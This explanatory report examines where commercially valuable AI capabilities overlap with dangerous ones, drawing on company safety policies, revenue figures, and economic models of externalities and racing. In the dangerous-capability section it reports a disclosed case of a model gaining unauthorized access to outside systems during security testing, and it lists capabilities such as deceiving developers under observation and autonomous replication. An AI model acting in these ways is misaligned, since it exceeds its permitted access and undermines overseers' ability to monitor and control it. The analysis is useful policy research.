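# Commercially valuable and dangerous AI capabilities: where they coincide and where they come apart

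## What do customers pay AI companies for, and which capabilities count as dangerous?

Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, train large AI models and charge for access to them. The models are general-purpose, so the same one can draft a contract for one customer and write software or analyze a protein for another. Some of the skills customers pay for could also help someone do a great deal of damage. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from a Washington think tank, argues that national security experts have followed what the models can do more closely than how the companies plan to make money from them. The two subjects are connected because a company decides what to build partly by what it can sell.

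Repairing software and attacking it, for example, both begin with finding a flaw. Suppose a program copies a stranger's file into memory without first checking its length. To repair the program, a model has to read the code, notice the missing check, work out what sort of file would overrun the available space, and ideally build such a file to confirm that the program crashes. Then it writes the missing check. An attacker follows the same steps except for writing the check, and needs further skill to turn a crash into control of the machine. Anthropic already sells the ability to find and repair flaws through a product called Claude Security, which searches a customer's code for vulnerabilities and proposes fixes, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra. In April 2026, CNAS recounts, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found so many previously unknown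 flaws that the company was withholding it from public release.

### What makes a capability dangerous

A *dangerous capability* is something an AI system can do that could cause large-scale harm, whether because a person misuses it or because the system acts on its own. Anthropic disclosed to investors a case of a system acting on its own, in which its model gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during security testing (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). A skill is *dual-use* when it serves both legitimate and harmful purposes, as finding security flaws does.

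*Uplift* is how much further a person gets toward a harmful goal with an AI system than with the other means available. A model that repeats a library textbook gives a would-be weapon maker very little uplift, while one that can diagnose why an experiment failed might give a lot. Uplift depends on the baseline as much as on the model, and companies choose different baselines. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the independent AI evaluator METR, compares the written safety policies of twelve companies. OpenAI measures help with biological and chemical weapons against unlimited use of the tools that existed in 2021. Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI, and Meta considers how far frontier AI would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe.

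Whether a model counts as dangerous can depend on the baseline used to measure its uplift. A capable model measured against a fixed baseline from 2021 still counts as dangerous after free alternatives have caught up with it. Its uplift over whatever people can get today would shrink as those alternatives improved, although the world would be no safer.

Who receives the help also matters. In the version METR examined, Anthropic's policy has one level for a model that could significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It has a higher level for a model that could substantially help a state weapons program that already has expert teams.

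The table gives the capabilities that the twelve policies tracked as of December 2025, drawn from METR's comparison.

| Capability | Harm in view | Companies that list it |
|---|---|---|
| Help with biological or other mass-casualty weapons | A malicious group builds a weapon it could not otherwise have built | All except Cohere |
| Cyberoffense | Automated or improved attacks, for instance on critical infrastructure | Ten companies; Cohere lists malware, Naver has no cyber entry |
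| Automated AI research | AI development speeds up because models do the work of expert researchers | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft, Amazon |
| Persuasion | Manipulation on a large scale, for instance of an election | Google DeepMind, NVIDIA |
| Autonomous replication | A model copies itself across servers and earns money to keep running | Magic by name; Naver and xAI list "loss of control" more broadly |
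| Deceiving developers | A model behaves well under observation while pursuing other aims | Google DeepMind, under misalignment |

Companies agree strongly on the first two rows, but agreement drops quickly in the rows below. A capability's absence from a company's list is weak evidence that it is harmless, because companies write and revise their own lists.

Most of the policies set *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous capability at which the company must strengthen its protections. The company tests a model during training and before release, trying to draw out the most it can do. If the results reach a threshold, the company must guard the model's weights (the file of learned numbers that a thief could copy and run) more closely and add safeguards against misuse before customers get access. At OpenAI, a model that reaches the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release,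 and one that reaches "Critical" needs them while it is still in development. METR found that nine of the twelve policies set conditions for halting a release and eight set conditions for halting development.

Thresholds are awkward for businesses because they depend on what a model can do, regardless of why customers bought it. A model meant for ordinary software teams can cross the cyber threshold, and the company then faces delays, blocked requests and lost customers on its main product. The company also decides where the threshold sits. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, but developers set the thresholds themselves.

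### How a skill gets into a model

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, including books, web pages and computer code. It can learn virology without anyone deliberately teaching it, because the text contains virology and knowing some of it improves the model's predictions.

Next, developers train the model with reinforcement learning. They give it tasks, score its attempts, and adjust its parameters to make high-scoring behavior more likely. In programming, a task might be to fix a bug in a real program, and the score might depend on whether the repaired program passes its tests. After many attempts, the model gets better at fixing bugs, and often at related tasks too.

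Every such task costs money. Somebody has to write it, build its software environment, devise a scoring method that the model cannot easily fool, and pay for the computing. A company cannot train on everything, and expected sales influence what it chooses. CNAS makes the general point that companies direct research resources in line with commercial incentives. *When the growth story becomes a revenue story (OpenAI)* (Neely, 2026) quotes an early December 2026 memo to staff in which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the company would sometimes "build for people and companies who can pay for a new capability" before offering it to everyone. *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (PYMNTS, 2026) also reports that short-term revenue now comes ahead of adding users. The quoted line is about products and does not mention training tasks, but a company that prioritizes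 launches by who can pay has an obvious reason to prioritize its training the same way.

Legal duties and technical factors, as well as sales, influence which capabilities AI companies develop. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company is a public benefit corporation, which Delaware law requires to weigh its stockholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects and against a stated public purpose. Programming is lucrative, but it is also easy to score automatically, so fast progress in coding does not prove that revenue drove it.

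*Targeted training* means training on tasks chosen to improve one skill. A *by-product capability* is a skill that improves through training aimed at something else. People disagree about which better explains the models' ability to attack computer systems.

### What sells now

CNAS divides the demand for AI into four *end markets*, or classes of final customer: enterprises, consumers, governments, and the AI company itself, which can use its own models to earn money indirectly. CNAS expects enterprises and governments to be the more cautious buyers.

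Anthropic's sales are better documented than OpenAI's. On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed its S-1, the registration statement required before a US public share offering. A week later it added third-quarter results, which *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) covers in detail. An outside auditor has checked the annual accounts in the S-1, but the 2026 figures are interim and unaudited. Anthropic has since listed on the Nasdaq, raising a record $81.3 billion according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. OpenAI expects to list next year, and for now its numbers come from leaks and press reports. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* explains that the journalist Ed Zitron made OpenAI's audited 2025 total public and the *Financial Times* verified it. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to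 $10 Billion in Third Quarter* gives the latest quarterly figure, based on a person familiar with what the company told investors.

| Company and period | Revenue | Standing of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.07 billion | Audited, leaked (Cape Fear Advisors) |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.59 billion | Audited, filed (Sacra) |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | About $10 billion | Unaudited, press report (The Information) |
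| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | Unaudited, filed (Rijo) |

Anthropic looks like a much larger business than OpenAI in the last two rows, partly because the two companies count revenue differently. Both sell partly through cloud providers such as Microsoft. When a customer spends a dollar that way, Anthropic counts the whole dollar as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share, roughly 20 cents, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. About 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through cloud providers. If that proportion held in the third quarter and Anthropic counted only 20 cents of each of those dollars, its revenue would drop to about $10.4 billion, close to OpenAI's. This is a rough estimate because actual shares vary by contract, but it is a good reason not to read much into the ranking.

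**Enterprises** bring in most of the money at both companies. Anthropic's usage-based charges came to $13.06 billion in the first half of 2026 and its subscriptions to $3.22 billion, a split of about 80 to 20, according to the notes to its accounts cited in *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了*, from the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园 (GeekPark). The subscription figure includes corporate plans as well as personal ones, so individuals' subscriptions must account for less than a fifth of revenue. More than 11,900 customers each paid at least $100,000 over the twelve months to September, and according to Sacra they supplied 74% of revenue, while some 40 million smaller customers supplied the other 26%. The five largest customers made up about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of the year.

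Much of what these customers buy is software work. Anthropic's products include a platform for companies that build their own tools and two agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps using other software. Cowork does office work, and Claude Code plans, writes, tests and debugs programs (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). Employers on Anthropic's enterprise plan pay less than $75 a month on average for each employee who does not use Claude Code. For the top 5% of enterprise users, who do use it, they pay about 20 times as much, or less than $1,500 a month (极客公园).

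The pricing explains the difference. Anthropic charges by the token, a fragment of a word that the model reads or writes. According to Sacra, a million output tokens cost $20 on Opus 5.5 and $50 on Fable 5.1, a model for demanding, long-running projects. A chat uses few tokens, while an agent that reads a whole codebase, makes changes, runs the tests and tries again uses many more. Anthropic also charges 8 cents per active hour for agents it hosts. The longer a model can usefully work without a person stepping in, the more the company earns from each customer. This ability also bears directly on danger, because a harmful autonomous system would need to work unsupervised for long periods.

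It is less clear how long the coding boom can last. Anthropic's revenue grew 144% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, then 47% from the second to the third. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code and the company's other products is nearing saturation. Price cuts may also explain some of the slowdown, since Anthropic estimates that they reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. If coding demand levels off, the company will have to find growth elsewhere, and it is looking at areas including biology and medicine.

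OpenAI came to the enterprise market from the consumer market. At the start of 2026 about 60% of its revenue came from consumers. By August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, had told shareholders that most revenue came from enterprises, according to IT之家's *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (2026), which relays a CNBC report. In July alone enterprise revenue grew 32% and consumer revenue 20%. OpenAI had not expected enterprise revenue to match consumer revenue until the end of the year.

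**Consumers** are by far the largest group by headcount. About 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, most of them on the free tier, but Neely reports that Brockman told staff in a memo that this is no longer the number that matters. OpenAI has begun testing advertisements in the free and low-priced tiers, which would bring in revenue from people who pay little or nothing. Anthropic counts the computing its free users consume as a sales and marketing expense, a category that totaled $3.81 billion in the first half of 2026. The consumer market still matters for safety, because a billion people can misuse a product or be harmed by it whether or not they pay for it.

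**Governments'** share of AI revenue is hard to estimate. Anthropic splits its revenue by method of payment, so it counts a public agency's purchases through a cloud provider as usage-based charges, together with those of other customers. Demand certainly exists, and CNAS note that American military operations already use AI systems. Dealing with governments can also be risky for the seller. Anthropic listed its continuing legal fight with the Department of War among the risks it described to investors.

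The last market is **the company itself**, which uses AI in its own business instead of selling it. CNAS give the example of a firm that uses AI to target its own advertising better. An AI laboratory has more to gain from faster research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as a bet on "closing the loop", meaning that Claude helps to build better versions of Claude, and adds that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. That is a commentator's summary, though the company's own risk disclosures point in the same direction. In the early November amendment, Anthropic warned that it might "imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress, and on November 10 it said it had met the definition, based on what it expects from future models. Outsiders can't tell how large this internal market is, because its costs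 are included in the $9.86 billion that Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, which also covers serving paying customers.

### Three questions to ask of each capability

Customers sometimes pay for a dangerous skill itself, as when a company buys a tool to find flaws in its own code. The seller then has a reason to train for that skill directly. Demand can also discourage dangerous behavior. An agent that conceals its mistakes is both dangerous and a bad purchase, so customers who notice will want less of it. If customers have no use for a dangerous skill, demand neither encourages nor discourages it.

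A lack of buyers for a dangerous skill offers little protection if training for skills that people do pay for also produces it. Suppose nobody wanted to pay for help with dangerous pathogens, but the training that made a model good at drug discovery also made it good at providing that help. The company would have created a hazard without setting out to, and removing it might mean giving up part of the product.

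*Can a company withhold it from misusers without losing sales?* Anthropic is trying this with one underlying model in two forms. Fable 5.1 is the general product. Mythos 5.1, according to Sacra, is the same model with different safeguards, and only customers in trusted programs for cybersecurity and life sciences can use it. If such vetting worked perfectly, a company could sell to defenders and refuse attackers while losing little revenue. Anthropic's figures suggest that turning customers away can be expensive. It estimates that 5% to 7% of its $33.2 billion revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules. The estimate covers breaches of commercial terms as well as of the usage policy, so the part that involves dangerous capabilities could be far smaller.

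## Why would a company build a capability that could cause more harm than it earns?

When an AI company turns away a customer who might misuse its model, it loses a sale, while the harm it prevents would mostly have fallen on other people. Economists call a harm or benefit to people who are neither buyer nor seller an *externality*, and factory smoke is the textbook example. Externalities can also be good. If a bank pays an AI company to find a flaw in a program that millions of people use, and the program's maintainers fix it, everyone else who runs the program becomes safer without paying anything.

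A company that cares only about profit ignores harms and benefits to outsiders, so it will tend to do too much of what harms them and too little of what helps them. The size of the error depends on how large the harm is and how much of it the company would have to pay for.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a capability earns an AI company $10 billion a year in profit. Each year, it also has a 0.1% chance of leading to $10 trillion in harm, about a third of what the US economy produces in a year. The expected harm is 0.1% of $10 trillion, or $10 billion a year, which equals the profit.

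The company counts only what its owners could lose. It is worth $1 trillion, and they cannot lose more than that however bad the disaster is, because shareholders are not personally responsible for a company's debts. A 0.1% chance each year of losing $1 trillion is an expected loss of $1 billion a year. The capability earns $10 billion a year, so the company still expects to gain $9 billion and goes ahead.

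Suppose a safeguard would remove 90% of the risk, a reduction worth $9 billion a year to society and $0.9 billion a year to the company. If the safeguard costs $3 billion a year in staff, computing and lost sales, society should want it, but a profit-maximizing company should refuse it. The same is true at any annual cost between $0.9 billion and $9 billion.

Each row below changes one number and keeps the others as they were.

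| What changes | Expected harm per year | Company's expected loss per year | Safeguard's value to society | Safeguard's value to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $10 billion | $1 billion | $9 billion | $0.9 billion |
| The harm is $100 trillion | $100 billion | $1 billion | $90 billion | $0.9 billion |
| The yearly chance is 0.5% | $50 billion | $5 billion | $45 billion | $4.5 billion |
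| The company is worth $100 billion | $10 billion | $0.1 billion | $9 billion | $0.09 billion |
| The harm is $500 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.45 billion | $0.45 billion |

Making the disaster ten times worse doesn't change the company's expected loss, because it would lose everything either way. A higher probability does raise that loss, but the company would withdraw the capability only if the yearly chance rose above 1%, and by then the expected harm would be $100 billion a year. In the last row, the harm is smaller than the company's worth, so the company values the safeguard exactly as much as society does.

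That agreement holds only if the company pays for all the harm. If a criminal uses a model along with a dozen other tools, the victims may never learn which model it was, and a court might not blame the seller even if they did. The company's expected loss would then be lower than in the table.

The example also leaves out what customers gain beyond the price they pay. If they gained another $20 billion a year, the capability would be well worth selling, even with the risk. But the safeguard would still be worth $9 billion, so the case for making a capability safer is much stronger than the case for never building it.

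### Losses that a company cannot pay

Lawyers call someone who cannot pay what a court awards "judgment proof". *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) argues that a person with $30,000 treats an accident that would cost $100,000 exactly like one that would cost $30,000. Its corporate example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that considers building a nuclear plant, where an accident could cost billions. The utility may build a plant it should not build, and may then spend too little on running it safely.

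Let *x* be the amount spent on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident, which falls as *x* rises, and *L* the loss if one happens. The best level of care for society minimizes *x + p(x)L*. A risk-neutral injurer whose assets *y* are smaller than *L* minimizes *x + p(x)y* instead. The smaller *y* is, the less care the injurer takes, and below some level of assets it takes none.

This is a bigger problem for small companies than for large ones. A trillion-dollar company can pay for almost any ordinary accident, so the limit on what it can pay matters only for catastrophes. A start-up selling the same capability reaches its limit much sooner. People with few assets also have less reason to buy insurance, because part of the premium would cover losses they would never have paid. Partly for this reason, *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) considers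 making insurance compulsory.

### What companies choose to invent

The discussion so far has assumed that the capability already exists and the company only has to decide whether to sell it. Companies also decide which capabilities to develop. *Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) sets out a theory of how profit influences such choices, to explain why some periods produce technology that helps skilled workers and others produce technology that helps unskilled ones. *Directed Technological Change* (2016), a set of Acemoglu's lecture slides, explains that developing a technology is more profitable when its products sell at higher prices (the price effect) and when more people can use it (the market size effect).

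There is good evidence for the market size effect in medicine. Acemoglu and Linn, in *Market Size in Innovation*, used changes in the US population to find drug markets that had grown or shrunk for reasons unrelated to scientific progress. A 1% increase in the potential market for a category of drug led to 4% to 6% more new drugs in that category. Some of these were generic copies, but the number of new non-generic drugs rose too.

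Neither effect includes harm to outsiders. Suppose the company in the worked example can afford only one of two training programs. One would produce the $10 billion capability with its $10 billion of expected harm, and the other would produce a harmless capability that earns $8 billion. The company picks the dangerous one because it expects $9 billion from it after subtracting its own possible losses. Society would be $8 billion a year better off with the harmless one, leaving aside what customers gain.

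The theory fits AI less well than it fits drugs. Developing a heart medicine does not usually give a drug company a cancer medicine too, but training an AI model for one job often improves it at others. Market size is therefore a reasonable guide to what a company will train a model to do, but a poorer guide to everything the trained model will be able to do.

### Who pays for safety when companies sell to other companies?

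Many businesses that buy AI use it to serve their own customers, so its failures can damage their reputations. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) modeled how much safety such a market would produce with one AI provider and several competing firms that use its product. Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies with a chatbot that might give customers bad legal advice about canceling a booking. The agencies would suffer the reputational damage or fines, while the provider is assumed to suffer neither.

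The companies move in this order:

1. The provider chooses how much to spend on safety training, which benefits every agency.
2. Each agency bargains separately with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each agency chooses how much more safety training to pay for, which benefits only that agency.
4. The agencies decide how much to sell, and compete for customers.

Tsoy solves the model backwards from the last step because everyone in it looks ahead. An agency with a safer chatbot has fewer accidents to pay for, which lowers its cost per booking. It can then sell more, partly by taking business from its rivals. The agency considers its whole gain but not its rivals' loss, so it spends more on safety than would maximize the industry's combined profit.

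The strength of this effect follows from Tsoy's formulas. An agency's own gain from lower costs is (2 + γ(*m* − 2)) / (2 − γ) times the industry's gain, where *m* is the number of agencies and γ runs from 0, for unrelated products, to 1, for identical ones. With five agencies and γ at 0.5, the agency gains 2.3 times as much as the industry. But stronger competition also lowers the agencies' profits and can reduce their total spending on safety.

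The provider has the opposite problem. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that $10 million of safety training would save each of five agencies $3 million, or $15 million altogether. The provider has to spend the money before it negotiates its fees. If it has half the bargaining power, it can then raise them by only $7.5 million, so it does not do the training, even though the training would leave the six companies $5 million better off overall. The agencies would pay for it as a group, but each negotiates alone. Tsoy concludes only that the provider may invest too little, because competition between agencies can also make them willing to pay more for a safer model. Moving some of the existing liability from the agencies to the provider only raises the fees by enough to cover it.

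The agencies spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's profit, but that is a low standard, and Tsoy's main measure of welfare leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers. The result therefore doesn't show that the market produces too much safety overall.

More importantly, Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risk. The accidents in the model are frequent and fairly small, they increase in proportion to use, and the firms that use the AI pay for them. None of this holds for a pandemic or an attack on a power grid. A travel agency has a strong commercial reason to want a chatbot that gets cancellation rules right, but very little reason to pay extra for one that refuses to help with a pathogen, since its customers would never notice the difference.

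Competition among customers can even work against safety. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that firms that keep strict human oversight of their AI systems will lose ground to firms that let AI make more of the decisions. This is compatible with Tsoy's result, because competition rewards a firm for preventing accidents it would have to pay for itself but puts it at a disadvantage if it takes precautions that benefit only others.

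### Racing

AI companies also compete, and being first may be worth a great deal. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model of this competition. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. That team's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

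A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is what Armstrong and colleagues call "enmity". A team does not mind who wins if *e* = 0, and losing is as bad as a disaster if *e* = 1.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by ε, so the expected loss is ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = μ/(*en*). If that number is above 1, they choose complete safety.

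With μ and enmity *e* both equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Halving the enmity between two teams reduces the chance to zero. If *e* stays at 1, the chance with two teams rises from 50% to 67% when each team learns its own capability, or when both learn everyone's.

The model doesn't include money, so the teams could be companies afraid of losing a market or governments afraid of losing a war. The result depends on there being a single winner, on precautions slowing a team down, and on each team choosing its safety level once, without being able to respond to the others.

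In the worked example, the company took risks because other people would bear most of the harm. In a race, it has another reason to take risks, because a rival may win. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to separate these two forces in a model of three labs. A catastrophe at any one lab wipes out all three, but each lab counts only its own loss from the danger it adds. In the model, racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. If one rule set the pace for all three, the same progress would take 69 months, with a 4.1% chance of catastrophe. That rule maximizes only the labs' joint payoff, so it still ignores what everyone else could lose.

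Removing the contest for first place, while leaving the externality alone, closes more than 90% of the gap in catastrophe probability. The contest accounts for less of the gap if the externality is removed first, and its average share over both orders is 65%. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, that average drops to 44%.

These percentages warrant caution because they depend on Gan's assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that racing labs put half of their computing into research. Gan then adjusted the strength of the contest until the labs in the model chose to do so. In effect, the share attributed to the contest is whatever the other forces don't account for, and the contest matters less if real labs would race less hard than Gan assumed. The model also counts the prize for leadership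 but not the revenue that labs earn from customers.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues, more bleakly, that the risk of catastrophe does not affect a company's choice between racing and waiting. If a company thinks there is a 10% chance of disaster whoever gets there first, it faces the same 10% either way, so the danger gives it no reason to wait, however bad the disaster would be. The argument depends heavily on that belief. If a company thinks its own haste makes disaster more likely, as each lab's does in Gan's model, the danger does give it a reason to wait.

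### How much risk would a careful society accept?

A society that counted every harm might still accept some risk. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines a single planner who decides for everyone how long to run a powerful AI. Each year of use raises living standards by 10% and carries a 1% chance of human extinction. The planner should continue until a year of life is worth 10 times a year's consumption, which is the growth rate divided by the risk. Jones puts the current American ratio at about 6, since a year of life is worth around $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000. The ratio rises as people become richer.

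How long the planner should run the AI depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as people get richer. In one standard formula, logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. The planner runs the AI for 40 years, makes everyone 55 times richer, and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. In another common formula, where well-being has an upper limit, the planner stops after four and a half years, with people 57% richer and a 4% chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the planner never starts under either formula.

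Longer lives can justify more risk than higher consumption can. In a second version of the model, the planner decides once whether to adopt the AI. With the ceiling on well-being, the planner should accept a one-time extinction risk of up to 4.9%, or up to 29% if the AI also halves the yearly death rate. Jones describes the yearly risks of 1% and 2% as "completely made up", so the results are useful mainly for showing which assumptions matter. The important one for a company is that the planner counts everyone's life, while the company in the worked example counts $1 trillion.

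*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) adds learning, which Jones's planner does not do. In its model, an economy has many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a faster-growing new one. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous, in which case some sectors will be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster is weak evidence that the technology is safe. A sector should switch once the extra output outweighs the risk of being stuck with a harmful technology, so the best path is to adopt slowly at first and speed up later.

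In Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration, the chance that the new technology is disastrous starts at 20%. The old technology grows at 2% a year. If the new one grows at 2.6%, adoption across the whole economy should take about 40 years, and if it grows at 3.8%, almost 60. Adoption should be slower in the second case because they assume damage is proportional to how capable the technology is, so faster growth also means a worse disaster.

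Private firms make the same calculation but count only their own share of the damage, so they switch too early. Sectors may also switch in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. Much of this depends on their assumption that society learns about the dangers at the same rate however many sectors adopt the technology. If people discover the dangers mainly by using it, some early adoption is worthwhile, ideally in sectors where mistakes are easy to reverse.

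### Reasons for less pessimism

A company can lose far more from an accident than the accident costs its victims. Suppose an accident with an AI system would cause $2 billion of damage and scare away customers who bring in $50 billion of business. The company would have good reason to spend more on preventing it than the damage alone would justify. Concern for their reputation makes the travel agencies in Tsoy's model spend so much on safety, and the same concern probably explains much of the care AI companies take to avoid embarrassing or offensive answers. It cannot motivate the same extra spending to prevent a catastrophe, because a company that has already lost everything has no more business to lose.

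Fear of disaster may be a stronger deterrent, because the people who run AI companies would suffer the same catastrophe as everyone else and might die in it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing development so that safety research could catch up, and that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. Critics suspect that government action on such calls would mainly protect the established companies.

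Fudenberg and Koh ask whether two firms might slow AI development out of self-interest alone. In their model, safety research advances at a steady rate, and whenever the leading firm's AI gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. The firms race if that risk is low, but if it is high, racing is no longer stable and they keep pace with safety research. At intermediate levels of risk, they may do either, depending on what each expects the other to do.

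As a rough calculation, suppose profits grow by 10% a year when both firms race, and safety research moves half as fast as the firms can. Slowing to the pace of safety research would cut that growth to 5%. By Fudenberg and Koh's formula, the firms do better by slowing down together only if racing carries a yearly risk of disaster above about 5%. Racing would still be more profitable with a 4% yearly chance of a worldwide catastrophe, because the firms in the model count only their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that slowing down would be easier if firms also cared about the harm to society.

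Fudenberg and Koh also find that slowing down gets harder when firms can hide their progress, since a firm can then build a lead before its rival notices. An older model by Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing about rivals makes a race more dangerous. The results differ largely because teams in the older model choose once, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can watch each other and respond. Real AI companies can respond too, so the newer model is probably the better guide to whether openness helps.

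Personal fear is also a limited restraint. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) describes someone deciding whether to release a large model that has a 1% chance of being an existential threat. This person values humanity's future highly, but less than ten times as much as their career, so a 1% chance of losing that future matters less to them than a tenth of their career. Canceling the project would do their career great damage. If they also expect someone else to release a similar model anyway, even their small reason for stopping mostly disappears. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, several safety researchers left OpenAI and other leading labs in 2024, saying that commercial deadlines were taking precedence over safety. Such departures may embarrass a company, but they also leave it with fewer staff who are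 worried about the risks.

Another objection is that profit gets too much of the blame. The United States built the atomic bomb during the Second World War largely because it feared that Germany would build one first. The Soviet Union ran a large biological weapons program for years after signing the treaty that banned such weapons. Neither project had customers. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, enmity alone is enough to produce a dangerous race, and Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Removing the profit from AI could therefore leave much of the danger.

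The objection is right about races, but the profit motive can still cause harm. Profit attracts companies and investors with no hostile intent, and more competitors usually make a race more dangerous. Seeking profit can also produce dangerous knowledge as a by-product, whereas the Soviet scientists set out to make weapons.

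## Do dangerous skills appear as by-products of training for paid work?

A simple relation separates the two ways in which a model can acquire a dangerous skill:

dangerous skill = carry-over from general ability + effect of targeted training

Carry-over is the part of a model's improvement at a dangerous skill that comes from getting better at reading, reasoning, programming and working through long tasks. The rest comes from practising the dangerous skill itself.

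Suppose a company spends a year improving a programming assistant, and the model's score on a hacking test rises from 30 to 50. If 15 of those 20 points carried over from general improvement and the rest came from hacking exercises, the model would have reached 45 without the exercises. To avoid the hazard, the company would have to restrict access to the model, try to remove the skill, or give up some of the general improvement that its customers pay for. If only 5 points carried over, the company could have kept the score to 35 by leaving out the exercises, and the assistant would have been nearly as good.

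Adding the two terms is a simplification, because general ability also makes targeted training more effective. A model too weak ever to succeed at a hacking exercise never earns a reward, so it learns little from the practice. Some training also falls between general and targeted training. Practice at finding and repairing flaws builds attack skills too, but a company that left it out would lose sales.

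### Hazardous knowledge rises with general ability

If carry-over is strong, models that do well on ordinary tests should also know more about dangerous subjects. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked this in *Safetywashing*, a study of whether supposed safety tests really measure general ability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve ordinary tests, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then used principal component analysis to combine the twelve scores into the weighted sum that differed most between models. This sum, the capabilities score, captured 70.8% of the variation in the models' results.

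Next, they ranked the models by capabilities score and by score on each safety test, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the capabilities ranking and each safety ranking. The correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy is a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. As with the study's other tests, a higher score meant a safer model, so models lost points for correct answers. Scores correlated with general ability at −0.88 for biology, −0.81 for chemistry and −0.86 for cybersecurity, which means the more capable models knew considerably more dangerous material.

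If the capabilities score captures 70.8% of the variation in the twelve ordinary tests, its average squared correlation with them is 0.708, so its correlation with a typical test is roughly 0.84. Hazardous knowledge correlated with the score at 0.81 to 0.88, about as strongly as another test of general ability would.

However, the models ranged from one with half a billion parameters to some of the strongest open-weight models of the time, and almost any two tests would rank those strong models above the small one. The rankings may differ much more among the few models at the top. Answering questions about viruses or software flaws also takes much less ability than carrying out an attack.

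The correlation doesn't prove that one skill produces the other, either. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that among recent frontier models, release date mattered most, and training compute added little after accounting for the date. If companies add more programming and hacking exercises every year, newer models will be better at both, even if neither kind of practice helps with the other.

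Later research is also consistent with models being unusually good at one thing. *One Capability or Many?* cites Ilić and Gignac's study of 591 models, in which pairs of tests had an average correlation of 0.73. Squaring that gives 0.53, so one test accounts for only about half of the variation in another. Other studies it reviews split ability into three or eight separate factors, a difference partly due to their different rules for counting factors.

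Small samples are another reason for caution. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined tests of whether AI agents behave safely or can recognize unsafe behavior. One measure's correlation with general knowledge was 0.85 across the first nine models but fell to 0.16 when the sample grew to 20. The hazardous-knowledge results are more reliable because they cover 26 models and are similar across three subjects, but those models are from 2024.

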